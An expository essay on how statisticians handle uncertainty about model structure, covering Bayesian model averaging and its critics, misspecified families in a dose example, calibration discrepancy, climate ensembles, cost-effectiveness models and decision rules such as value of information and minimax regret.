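David Cox objected to putting probabilities on structures at all. A 1988 report on AIDS in England and Wales, from a group Cox chaired, had shown the forecasts of 11 models with two pages on their strengths and weaknesses. Cox asked where the prior probabilities would have come from, and feared "an air of bogus quantification". Draper replied that the same question applies to the error distributions every statistician assumes. A government with a fixed budget also has to weigh the forecasts somehow, and if the statistician doesn't do it, officials will do it by intuition. This reply is strong when someone has to make a decision, but weaker when the purpose is to inform readers who will make different decisions. Draper recommends showing those readers each structure's forecast and probability alongside the average.

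John Tukey objected that the result of averaging depends on how many similar models are on the list. Suppose one model predicts with a standard deviation of 10 and several others with a standard deviation of 1, all with the same mean and the same probability. The averaged prediction has a standard deviation of 5.1 if there are three precise models, but only 2.9 if there are twelve. Tukey would have used the widest limits from any model that the data did not rule out. Draper agreed that near-duplicates should split the prior probability that a single model would have had, but thought that planning for the worst case in every problem would exhaust a limited budget. Splitting the probability solves the problem in Tukey's example, provided the analyst can recognise which models are near-duplicates.

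Michael Lavine pointed out a problem with extrapolation. If the shuttle had flown thousands more times above 53°F, the posterior would have settled on one curve and one set of parameter values, and the calculated uncertainty at 31°F would have fallen to almost nothing, even with no flights in the cold. Draper replied that analysts should make the list of structures finer as data accumulate. This would help, but they would have to add structures that differ only where they have no data.

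Pötscher also noticed a circularity. Draper allowed analysts to look at the data when deciding which structures to include, so they used the data twice, which is the problem averaging was supposed to fix. Draper conceded the point but saw no complete solution, because an analyst who fixes the list in advance may find that nothing on it fits the data. Draper maintained that averaging reuses the data considerably less than selecting a single structure does.

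George Box, whose work with Hill on choosing experiments dated from 1967, praised Draper's analysis of "dead data sets" but wanted statisticians to help scientists decide what data to collect next, while the model is still changing. Draper agreed, and remarked that nobody had adequate engineering studies of how O-rings lose their resilience between 53°F and 31°F on the night before the Challenger launch. Averaging over models could measure the resulting uncertainty, but reducing it would have required tests of cold O-rings.

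## 1994 to 2026: what happens when every candidate family is wrong

Draper's weights add up to one over the structures on the list, and they would do so even if the real process were not among them. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith's textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994) separates three situations, with names that statisticians still use:

- M-closed: one of the listed families is true, and the analyst doesn't know which.
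- M-complete: the analyst has a full description of the process, but it is too unwieldy to use, so the listed families serve as approximations to it.
- M-open: nobody has written down the true process, and the listed families are all there is.

The dose example has so far been M-closed. In the M-complete case, a pharmacologist might have a trusted simulation that models every receptor in a tissue but takes a week to run, and could check either equation against it. In the M-open case, there is no such simulation.

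A probability of 0.88 for the linear family can be read as the probability that the family is true only in the M-closed case. Otherwise the analyst already knows that the family is false. The Bayes factor of 7.1 is still meaningful, because it compares the families' predictions whether or not either family is true. But it shows only that the linear family predicted the data about seven times as well as its one listed rival, not whether either predicted it well.

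### The nearest wrong family

The probabilities still settle down as data accumulate. Let q be the true distribution of a measurement and p the distribution that some model gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model is

K = average of ln[q(y)/p(y)], for y drawn from q

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to a model's distribution is zero if the two match and positive otherwise. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior within a wrong family concentrates on the parameter values with the smallest divergence. When two wrong families are compared, each new measurement shifts the log Bayes factor, on average, by the difference between their smallest divergences. Unless these are equal, the probability of the family with the smaller one approaches 1, even though that family is false.

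In the dose example, the divergence is half the squared difference between the true mean and the predicted mean, averaged over the doses in the experiment. The nearest family therefore depends on which doses the experimenter chooses.

Suppose the true mean effect is 10·x^1.5, which lies between the two families, and an experimenter takes 200 readings. The table compares two ways of dividing them between half dose and full dose.

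| | 100 at half dose, 100 at full dose | 190 at half dose, 10 at full dose |
|---|---|---|
| Best s in the linear family | 9.41 | 7.58 |
| Best s in the quadratic family | 10.24 | 12.25 |
| Divergence per reading, linear | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Divergence per reading, quadratic | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Average log Bayes factor | 35 nats for the quadratic | 10.6 nats for the linear |

The even split gives odds of more than a thousand trillion to 1 for the quadratic family, and the lopsided split gives odds of about 40,000 to 1 for the linear family. With many full-dose readings, both curves have to pass close to 10 at full dose. The quadratic family then predicts about 2.5 at half dose and the linear family about 5, and the true value of 3.5 is closer to 2.5. With only ten full-dose readings, both families can miss badly at full dose to fit the half-dose readings, which the linear family does slightly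 better. The odds switch to favoring the linear family when the share of half-dose readings passes eight ninths.

These figures are averages over the noise. The log Bayes factor varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 23 nats for the even split and 18 for the lopsided one, so the data would favour the other family in about 6% of runs with the even split and 28% with the lopsided one. Still, one of the two wrong families would end up with a probability above 0.95 in about 97% of runs with the even split and 89% with the lopsided one.

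The parameter estimates are just as misleading. An analyst who fits the linear family after the lopsided experiment will report a full-dose effect of 7.58 with a standard deviation of 0.13, when the true effect is 10. After the even split, the same family gives 9.41 with a standard deviation of 0.09. If two laboratories each ran one of these experiments and both trusted the linear equation, their estimates would differ by more than eleven standard deviations, so they could at least tell that something was wrong.

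### Biological models whose ranking depends on the experiment

In *Model Selection in Systems Biology Depends on Experimental Design* (2014), Silk, Kirk and colleagues found the same dependence in much larger models. They simulated two chains of proteins, in which each protein controls the production of the next, with an unknown link from one chain to the other. The experimenter stimulates proteins, later measures another one, and tries to locate the link. When the true link was among the candidates, it received a probability of 1.

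Silk and colleagues then kept only two candidates, both wrong, and simulated 36,100 experiments that differed in the delay between two stimuli, the time of the first measurement and the number of measurements. With one measurement, most experiments could not separate the candidates, but some decisively supported one and some the other. With eight measurements, fewer experiments were uninformative, but each candidate still had decisive support from some of them. In another test, with 15 wrong candidates and 1,000 random experiments, the most frequent winner won fewer than half of the experiments, even with little noise.

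They also studied a pathway that cells use to respond to interferon, a signalling protein. A published model with 25 parameters served as the true system, and the candidates were simplified versions with 23 and 10 parameters. Early measurements strongly favoured the 10-parameter model, while later ones generally favoured the 23-parameter model. For some proteins, the choice of protein determined which model was favoured, almost regardless of when it was measured.

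This is especially a problem for discrimination experiments, because their designers look for the most decisive result. Silk and colleagues show a case in which the most informative experiment selects the model that predicts worse under most conditions. An experiment chosen at random would have been more likely to select the better model.

MacKay argued that the way an experimenter chooses data cannot bias Bayesian inference, which depends only on the data collected. Silk and colleagues reply that a new experiment also changes the competing models, since each must now describe the new conditions. MacKay is right about the calculation, because in both dose experiments the odds correctly summarise how well the families predicted those readings. But the same odds may not apply under other conditions, and Silk and colleagues advise against assuming that they do.

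But a wrong model can still lead to the right conclusion. In a simpler test, Silk and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into a model, then compared a true and a false hypothesis about how an extra component connects to the rest of the system. Model selection favored the true hypothesis in most cases, but certain kinds of error reversed the result even when they were relatively small.

### Checking a family without a rival

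George Box argued in 1980 that scientists need one kind of inference to estimate parameters within a model family, for which they can use Bayes' rule, and another to criticise the family itself. To criticise a family, he proposed checking how often it would produce data at least as surprising as the data observed. If it almost never would, scientists have reason to doubt the family, even without an alternative.

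In the lopsided dose experiment, such a check shows that the odds of 40,000 to 1 were between two families that both fit badly. The ten full-dose readings average about 10, with a standard error of 0.32, but the fitted linear family predicts 7.58. In a test of whether a single value of s can fit both doses, the linear family fails by about 8 standard errors and the quadratic by nearly 10.

In *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi put checks like this at the centre of Bayesian practice. An analyst fits a model, uses it to simulate data sets, compares them with the real data and revises the model where they differ. Gelman and Shalizi see little use in the posterior probabilities of whole models, since the models are all false.

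Bayesians who want to keep those probabilities can reasonably reply that with enough data every family fails some check, including families that are good enough for their purpose, and that an analyst who rejects them all still has to make predictions. John Kruschke argued in a comment on Gelman and Shalizi's paper that the checking itself can be Bayesian. A failed check suggests a new family, which the analyst can then compare with the old ones. In the dose example, the obvious new family is y = s·x^p + noise. Fitting it to either experiment gives an estimate of 1.50 for p, with a standard deviation of 0.04 for the even split and 0.05 for the lopsided one, so their results no longer conflict.

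Fauriat argues that a reasoning system cannot audit its own assumptions from within. This seems too strong, since readings at two doses are enough to show that both dose families are wrong. But the argument holds for conditions that nobody has sampled. Fauriat retells the story of a turkey that is fed every morning and is most confident just before the holiday. Similarly, if all 200 readings were at one dose, both families would fit them perfectly.

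### Reserving probability for an unknown theory

An analyst can also set aside some prior probability for "none of the above", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. Abner Shimony recommended this in 1970 so that scientists would stay open to theories not yet proposed. Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives a historical reason to make that probability large. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that their evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted.

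Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data under each hypothesis. "Some other equation" gives no definite probability to a reading of 3.5 at half dose, so the probability set aside for it can't be updated. In 1990 the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed comparing only the theories that scientists have stated, since the catch-all hypothesis cancels out of the ratio between them. That makes the calculation possible, but it gives only the probabilities of those theories relative to each other.

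A more practical reply is to use a deliberately vague family in place of the catch-all. One such family treats the mean effect at each dose as a separate unknown, with a normal prior of mean 5 and variance 25. Its log marginal likelihood is higher than that of the better of the two dose families by about 46 nats in the even experiment and 32 in the lopsided one. Even if its prior probability were one in a million, its posterior probability would be close to 1.

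The vague family can therefore show that the list of candidates is incomplete, but it can't supply the missing equation. After 200 readings at half and full dose, its prediction for a dose of 0.75 is still its prior. Bartlett's objection about the width of the prior also applies to this family, although the evidence here is strong enough that the conclusion holds for any sensible width.

### Weights chosen for prediction

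If the aim is prediction, the analyst may not need to know which family is true. Stacking, which David Wolpert introduced in 1992, chooses the weights that make the combined prediction as accurate as possible. Yuling Yao, Aki Vehtari, Daniel Simpson and Andrew Gelman extended it in 2018 to whole predictive distributions. Their method finds non-negative weights w_i, adding up to one, that maximise

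Σ_j ln [ Σ_i w_i · p(y_j | all the other data, S_i) ]

This is cross-validation applied to the mixture rather than to each family separately.

A simpler version of stacking minimises the squared error of the combined prediction. In the dose example, it gives the linear family a weight of 0.43 after the even experiment and 0.54 after the lopsided one, whereas averaging by posterior probability gives it practically zero and practically one. At a dose of 0.75, where there are no readings and the true mean is 6.50, stacking predicts 6.33 after the even experiment and 6.25 after the lopsided one. The family that the Bayes factor favours in each experiment predicts 5.76 and 5.69.

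Stacking works well here because the two families err in opposite directions. If both were too high everywhere, no mixture would help. The weights are not degrees of belief, so 0.43 is not the probability that one drug molecule acts alone. A Bayesian can fairly add that the family with a free exponent predicts better than the stacked mixture and also describes the curve. Stacking is most useful when nobody can think of such a family, or when fitting it would take too much computation.

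### Learning more slowly

Another response is to reduce the influence of the data. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen advocated this in 2017, in the form

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

where η (eta) is between 0 and 1. Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and smaller values make the posterior change more slowly. The method is known as tempering, or as using a power likelihood.

Their motivating example was a regression in which roughly half the data points had no noise, but every candidate family assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The best equation was simple and on the list, but ordinary Bayesian averaging gave too much weight to complicated equations and predicted badly. Tempering fixed this. When the list of families is very long, convergence on the nearest one can be extremely slow or fail, so Berk's result is less reassuring in that case.

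In the dose example, setting η = 0.1 reduces the odds for the quadratic family in the even experiment to about 38 to 1, and the odds for the linear family in the lopsided experiment to about 1.7 to 1. The false certainty is mostly gone, but the two experiments still favour different families. The value of 0.1 was arbitrary. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η by how well the tempered posterior predicts each new observation from the earlier ones. This takes extra computation and enough data to judge the predictions.

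Bayesians reply that the trouble in their regression came from assuming equal noise, and that a model with unequal noise would fix it without changing Bayes' rule. Changing the model is the better solution if the analyst knows which assumption has failed, but tempering is meant for analysts who don't know.

### A separate term for what the model gets wrong

In many fields there is no list of rival families, only one elaborate computer model that everyone knows to be imperfect. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed describing the imperfection explicitly:

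data = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

The discrepancy, δ(x), is the difference between reality and the simulator's output at its best parameter values. Its form is unknown, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over curves that tend to have similar values at nearby inputs. They illustrated the method with data from a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk in Russia.

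Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan studied a weakness of the method in 2014, using an example they called the simple machine. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) presents the main results. The machine turns effort x into work y. In theory y = β·x, where the efficiency β is 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The table gives the estimates of β, with standard deviations in brackets, for an analyst who fits the straight line and ignores friction.

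| Readings | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With efforts from 0.1 to 4, the true value is three standard deviations above the estimate after 11 readings and more than six after 91. More data make the analyst more certain of a wrong value, and that value changes with the range of efforts.

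Adding a discrepancy term stops this false certainty from growing, but it doesn't recover the true β. At an effort of 4 the real output is 2.17, which is compatible with β = 0.65 and a discrepancy of −0.43, or with β = 0.565 and a discrepancy of −0.09. For any β there is a curve δ(x) that reproduces the output exactly, so even unlimited data could not separate β from the discrepancy. Only the prior can separate them, and a prior centred on zero gives more weight to small discrepancies, which pulls β towards 0.565. O'Hagan reports that the posterior for β becomes much wider but still misses 0.65. More readings improve the predictions at an effort of 1.5, which is within the range of the data, but not at an effort of 6, which is beyond it.

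O'Hagan's remedy is better prior information. Friction causes no loss at zero effort and more loss as effort rises, so the discrepancy should start at zero, with zero slope, and then fall. This is a good answer to critics who reject the method because the parameter is unidentifiable, since it uses engineering knowledge where the data are uninformative. But the analyst needs to know roughly how the simulator is wrong and, to extrapolate, how the error behaves outside the range of the data.

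Other researchers have tried to remove the ambiguity by defining the true parameter. Rui Tuo and Jeff Wu defined it as the value that brings the simulator closest to reality, which is about 0.565 for the simple machine. In *Physical Parameter Calibration*, Li and Xiong (2022) accept this definition for a tuning parameter, which exists only to make a simulator fit, but not for a physical quantity like efficiency. In *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, Plumlee (2017) objects that Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach leaves the parameter undefined, which makes its posterior too broad. Plumlee instead restricts the discrepancy to curves that a small change in the parameters could not imitate.

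Li and Xiong instead require the average discrepancy over some range to equal a constant that the analyst chooses, with zero as the default. This makes the parameter identifiable, but its value depends on the constant chosen. For the simple machine with efforts from 0 to 4, an average discrepancy of zero implies an efficiency of about 0.57, and only an average of −0.15 gives 0.65. Li and Xiong acknowledge that different constraints define the parameter differently.

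Portone, White and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, put the uncertain term inside the model's equations, where known physics can constrain it. They object to adding the correction to the simulator's output because engineers often need to predict quantities they can't measure, such as those deep inside a structure, and a correction to the measured output doesn't carry over to them.

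Portone and colleagues illustrate their method with 100 readings of 1 + x + 0.1(x² + x³) for x between 0 and 2. The best-fitting straight line has an intercept of about 0.77 and a slope of about 1.56, but both true coefficients are 1. At x = 3 the line predicts about 5.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, while the true value is 7.6. They add a term c·x^α to the line, and treat c and α as varying around unknown averages so that their uncertainty doesn't vanish as data accumulate. The posteriors for the intercept and slope then include the true values. This is an easy test because a single power of x can closely approximate x² + x³ over that range, and the terms missing from real models may be harder to approximate.

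### Choosing experiments with a model that may be wrong

The choice of experiment also affects which parameters are estimated badly. In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator predicts a temperature of θ₁·t·e^(−θ₂t) at time t, but the real cooling is not exponential. With 91 measurements between times 0.1 and 1, the estimate of the initial heating rate θ₁ is 10.57, close to the true value of 10, but the estimate of the cooling parameter θ₂ is 0.159 instead of 0.413. With measurements between 0.4 and 4, the estimate of θ₂ is nearly right at 0.401, but the estimate of θ₁ rises to 12.77.

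White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) warn in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that combining experiments that reveal different things can make a model fit badly. They studied complex biological models in which the data leave many parameters poorly determined. Different mechanisms matter in different experiments, so a complementary set can bring in details that the model leaves out. The resulting bad fit makes estimation worse, but it also lets an investigator discover the omission.

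*Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* (Yang, Chen and Wu, 2025) describes how a design program that relies on a wrong model produces biased estimates and keeps choosing similar, uninformative experiments. The paper's method corrects the model as the experiments proceed. At each stage it chooses the measurement expected to give the most information about the physical parameters, estimates those parameters, and then trains a neural network to account for the remaining error. The paper tests the method on finding the source of a contaminant that drifts and spreads.

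This approach needs no list of rival families and avoids the heavy computation of a full posterior over the network's parameters, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between parameters and discrepancy. On the simple machine, a procedure like this could first estimate an efficiency near 0.57 and then train the network to fit the rest of the curve. After that, nothing in the data would move the estimate towards 0.65.

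Zhu and Hainy (2026), in *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models*, largely avoid the trade-off by choosing experiments to improve predictions of the physical response rather than parameter estimates. They keep Kennedy and O'Hagan's model. Their criterion combines the expected information gain about future responses at a chosen set of inputs with a score that favours places where the predicted curve bends sharply. In their simulations, adding this score could improve predictions substantially. Their goal suits the discrepancy model, which is best at prediction within the range of the data, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to know the machine's efficiency.

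*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) changes the updating rule instead. It replaces the likelihood with e^(−ω·loss), where the loss measures how badly a parameter value accounts for a reading and ω sets how strongly the data count. If the loss is minus the log likelihood, this is tempering, with ω in place of η. The paper mainly uses a loss that gives less weight to readings far from the model's prediction, and uses it both to choose experiments and to learn from them.

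One example involves locating two objects from the strength of their signals at chosen points. When some readings are corrupted, the standard method fails to find both objects, while the proposed method explores more widely and finds them. Across the tests, the proposed method does about as well as the standard one when the model is right and tends to do better when the model is wrong.

Their tests cover outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, but not a wrong equation for the mean. In the lopsided dose experiment, the ten full-dose readings lie about 2.4 above the linear family's prediction. A method that discounts surprising readings as probable errors would give these ten less weight, although they are the best evidence that the equation is wrong. An experimenter who sees such readings would do better to repeat them before deciding which explanation is right, because the gap should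 recur consistently if the equation is wrong but not if the readings were corrupted.

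## 2000 to 2026: how much each uncertainty matters to forecasts and decisions

People who forecast a pension fund or the climate fifty years ahead have to act on models that they can't check in time. *A discussion of parameter and model uncertainty in insurance* (2000) observes that actuaries commonly treat chance events rigorously, but not uncertainty about the parameters or the model. More recently, *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* reports that most energy studies that explore uncertainty vary only the parameters. That would be reasonable if parameters accounted for most of the uncertainty, and climate scientists have tested whether they do by varying both the parameters and the model structure.

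### Varying one model and comparing many

Global climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes, often hundreds of kilometres across. Most clouds are smaller than a box, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas. These formulas contain parameters with uncertain values, such as the speed at which ice falls.

A perturbed parameter ensemble is a set of runs of one model, each with a different combination of parameter values. In *The importance and future development of perturbed parameter ensembles*, Carslaw, Regayre and colleagues (2025) describe how modellers typically do 5 to 10 runs per parameter and use the results to train an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model. The emulator predicts the output for millions of other combinations, and the modellers can rule out those whose predicted output disagrees with observations. Because the equations stay the same,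 the remaining spread in output comes from the parameters.

A multi-model ensemble runs the same scenario on models built by different groups. These models differ in their equations, resolution and simplifications, so the spread in their results reflects part of the structural uncertainty.

Varying the parameters can also reveal a structural fault. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) defines structural errors as mismatches with observations that no change of parameter values can remove. If every parameter setting that simulates clouds well in one region simulates them badly in another, the error is probably in the equations. However, errors in the emulator or the observations can produce a similar mismatch.

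### How far one climate model can stretch

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the average surface temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 2004 a team led by James Murphy at the UK Met Office's Hadley Centre estimated how much climate sensitivity depends on parameter values. The team changed 29 of the roughly 100 parameters in its atmospheric model, one at a time, to produce 53 versions. It then predicted the sensitivity for 4 million random combinations of parameter values, assuming that the separate effects add up, and gave more weight to combinations that should reproduce today's climate well. The 5–95% range was 2.4 to 5.4°C. The team called this a lower limit on the uncertainty because it had not varied the model's structure.

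In 2005, Stainforth, Aina and colleagues used volunteers' home computers to vary six cloud and rain parameters of the same atmospheric model in combination (*Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response*). After they removed faulty runs, about 400 versions remained, with sensitivities from 1.9 to 11.5°C. The parameters' effects were not additive, and assuming that they were gave sensitivities that were systematically too low.

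| Ensemble | What differs | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy's team, 2004 | Parameters of one model | 2.4–5.4°C (5–95% range) |
| 15 models from different centres, cited by Murphy's team | Structure and parameters | 2.0–5.1°C |
| Stainforth and colleagues, 2005 | Parameters of one model | 1.9–11.5°C |

The 2005 result led to headlines about 11°C of warming. Schmidt and Rahmstorf (2005), in *11ºC warming, climate crisis in 10 years?*, replied that it was not new evidence that climate change was more serious than previously thought. Stainforth and colleagues' own checks support this. In their ensemble, 4.2% of the versions had sensitivities above 8°C, but none did when they excluded changes to one parameter, which controls how air mixes into rising clouds. The 4.2% is therefore a share of the versions they chose to run, not a probability, and they declined to turn their results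 into a probability distribution. But they could not rule out the extreme versions, because those versions reproduced today's climate about as well as other leading models did.

A more direct comparison concerns cloud feedback, the change in the Earth's energy balance that clouds cause for each degree of warming. Duffy, Medeiros and colleagues, in *Perturbing Parameters to Understand Cloud Contributions to Climate Change* (2024), analysed 206 runs of an American atmospheric model, CAM6, with different parameter values. Cloud feedback spanned 1.22 watts per square metre per degree across these runs, compared with 0.85 across different models. This shows that parameters matter about as much as the choice of model, but not that they matter more, because the range from lowest to highest tends to widen with the number of runs and there are far fewer than 206 models.

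Even so, varying one model's parameters cannot replace comparing models with different structures. Cloud feedback rose substantially from CAM5 to CAM6, and Duffy and colleagues found that changes in parameter values did not explain the increase.

### Why existing models are not a random sample

The world's climate models are not a random sample of all plausible ones, so their spread does not directly measure structural uncertainty. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that most studies include whichever models the modelling teams choose to contribute, a practice that Knutti called "model democracy" in 2010. Researchers have no agreed criteria for leaving a model out. Carslaw and colleagues add that the spread is an unquantified mixture of structural differences, parameter choices and natural climate variability.

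The spread has also not narrowed as models have improved. Climate Extremes' *The latest global climate models present challenges for generating climate projections* gives a climate sensitivity range of 2.1 to 4.7°C for one generation of models and 1.8 to 5.6°C for the next. The wider range doesn't mean that scientists knew less, because the earlier models may have agreed too closely or some of the later ones may be unrealistic.

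Shared assumptions make agreement among models less informative. Suppose that each model's error has variance 1 and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ (rho). The error of the average of n models then has variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

With ρ = 0.5, the average of 30 models has an error variance of 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.50 for two independent models. Adding more models of the same kind cannot bring it below 0.5. This is a version of Tukey's objection about near-duplicates, and the effect is hard to correct for because nobody knows ρ.

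### A defibrillator whose value depends on a curve

In health economics, the choice of model structure can reverse a recommendation. *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* (Jackson, Sharples and Thompson, 2010) compared implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, with drug treatment. It measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equivalent to one year in full health. The UK conventionally treats £20,000 as an acceptable price for a QALY.

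Their data covered 965 patients, whom researchers had followed for 3.7 years on average and about seven years at most. But the model had to predict costs and survival over the rest of a patient's life, starting at age 63. The main model, or base case, assumed that the risk of death stays constant after age 70. Jackson and colleagues compared it with nine alternatives:

- three changed which patient characteristics affect events such as hospital admissions
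- three replaced the stepwise effects of age with smooth curves (quadratic, cubic or quartic)
- three used the same curves but also let the effect of treatment vary with age

They didn't believe any of the ten structures was true, so they weighted each by the probability that it would predict a new data set best. To estimate this, they scored the structures by cross-validation, then randomly reweighted the observations 1,000 times and counted how often each structure scored best. The quartic curve received a weight of 66%. It would have received over 99% if they had made the weights proportional to a measure of predictive fit, as Bayesian averaging does with the marginal likelihood, even though its advantage may have depended on a few deaths after age 80.

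| Structure | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY | Probability of being cost-effective at £20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.89 | £16,800 | 0.67 |
| Other patient characteristics (three structures) | 1.89–1.92 | £16,500–£16,700 | 0.67–0.69 |
| Quadratic age curve | 1.32 | £29,500 | 0.13 |
| Quartic age curve | 1.29 | £38,000 | 0.06 |
| Average over all ten | 1.42 | £30,000 | 0.23 |

The base case's probability of 0.67 already allows for uncertainty about its 59 parameters. Changing the age curve reduced it to 0.06, while changing the patient characteristics hardly affected it. A second weighting method gave nearly the same average, with a probability of 0.25. But both methods assess the curves mainly at ages with plenty of data, while the results depend on ages with little. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest also showing how the result changes under different assumptions about the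 future.

Structural assumptions can also matter more together than separately. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* (Jackson, Thompson and Sharples, 2009) examines surgery for swollen arteries. In the base case, a newer operation had a 1% probability of being cost-effective. Removing any one of three assumed effects on death rates raised that probability to at most 8%, but removing all three raised it to 52%.

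Analysts still often report only parametric uncertainty. *Cost-effectiveness of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators for primary prevention in heart failure*, a 2026 study from Japan, gives a 52.7% probability that defibrillators are cost-effective there, based on random draws of the parameters. Like the 0.67 above, this figure depends on the model's structure being right. *Economic evaluation protocol for the PRevention Of sudden cardiac death* describes a similar parameter analysis planned for a current defibrillator trial, along with separate analyses that will vary assumptions such as how long the effect on mortality lasts.

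### What it is worth to know the answer

A large uncertainty matters to a decision only if resolving it could change what someone does. The expected value of perfect information about an unknown u measures this:

value of learning u = average over u of [the best expected benefit once u is known] − [the best expected benefit now]

Suppose the doctor in the dose example must decide, before any readings, whether to give a half dose. The net benefit of giving it is the mean effect minus a penalty of 3.75. The expected effect is 5 under the linear family and 2.5 under the quadratic, or 3.75 on average, so the expected net benefit is zero either way.

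If the doctor could first learn which family is right, they would give the dose under the linear family, for a net benefit of 1.25, and withhold it under the quadratic. Each family has probability 1/2, so learning the family is worth 1.25 ÷ 2 = 0.625.

If the doctor could learn s but not the family, the expected effect would be the average of 0.5s and 0.25s, which is 0.375s. The net benefit would be 0.375(s − 10), so the doctor would give the dose if s was above 10. This net benefit is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.75. Its negative values count as zero because the doctor would withhold the dose, which gives an average of 0.399 standard deviations, so learning s is worth about 0.30.

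Now suppose we must decide whether to give a full dose at a cost of 10. Both families predict the same effect, s, so learning which family is correct is worth nothing. Learning s is worth 0.399 × 2, or about 0.80.

| Decision | Learning the family | Learning s | Learning both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half dose at a cost of 3.75 | 0.625 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Full dose at a cost of 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

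The uncertainty is the same in both rows, so an experimenter choosing by expected information gain would choose the same experiment for either decision, but the doctor would not. If the half dose had a loss of only 2, the doctor would give it under either family, and learning the family would be worth nothing.

These values can't be added the way information gains in nats can. For the half dose, learning both unknowns is worth 0.65, less than the 0.925 you get by adding their separate values, because a doctor who knows the family would rarely change the decision after learning s.

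Jackson and colleagues' 2010 results allow a similar rough calculation. With a QALY valued at £20,000, the average over their structures favours drug treatment. The structures that favour defibrillators have a combined weight of 28%, and under them a defibrillator brings a net benefit of about £6,500 per patient. If we treat the weights as probabilities that each structure is right, learning the right structure would be worth about 0.28 × £6,500, or £1,800 per patient. But someone already sure of the base case's age effects would gain nothing from learning which patient characteristics to include, because defibrillators are worth their cost under all four options.

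### Choosing an emissions path without weights

Calculating the value of information requires a probability for each structure. Some analysts of climate policy think that nobody can supply such probabilities and use decision rules that don't need them. A July 2026 study by Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, does this with models that combine the economy and the climate. They built 100 structures from interchangeable modules:

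- five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions
- two climate models
- two models of the cost of cutting emissions, which differ in when removing carbon dioxide from the air becomes feasible
- five models of the economic damage from warming

For each structure, they averaged over the uncertain parameters and found the emissions path that gave the highest expected welfare. They then tested each of these 100 paths under all 100 structures and calculated its regret:

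regret = welfare of the best path for that structure − welfare of the chosen path

The minimax regret rule selects the path whose largest regret is smallest, and this path reaches zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidate paths reach zero after 2050, and 30% after 2100. When Rennels and colleagues instead gave every structure equal probability and maximised average welfare, the selected path reached zero nearly 30 years later than the minimax path.

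The minimax path cuts emissions early because emitting too much can cause far more regret than emitting too little. Exceeding the best emissions total by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon causes, on average, four times as much regret as falling short by the same amount, and the largest regret is fifteen times as high. The highest regrets come mostly from a damage model in which warming slows economic growth, so that losses build up over time. After averaging over the parameters, peak warming on the minimax path has a mean of 2.2°C and is at most 2.6°C under any structure. Across all combinations of paths and structures, it ranges up to 5°C.

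The results support a precautionary policy under these models, but the change of rule may not explain the whole 30-year gap. Rennels and colleagues also selected the path with the lowest average regret, which also reaches zero emissions in 2050. Yet minimising average regret should be equivalent to maximising average welfare, because the welfare of the best path for each structure doesn't depend on which path is chosen. Some of the gap may come from the restricted choice of paths, since the regret rules had to choose from the 100 candidates while the welfare calculation could use any feasible path. The date of zero emissions is also a crude way to compare paths, because total emissions largely determine peak warming.

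Minimax regret avoids assigning probabilities to structures, but it also depends heavily on which structures are included, and a single extreme one can determine the result. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that their two models of the cost of cutting emissions cover only a small part of the uncertainty about that cost.

### Is structural uncertainty a different kind of risk?

Bayesian averaging treats a probability of one half the same whether it comes from a fair coin or from complete ignorance about which of two equations is right, but many people don't. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People often prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain this, because if red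 seems less likely than one half, black must seem more likely than one half. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

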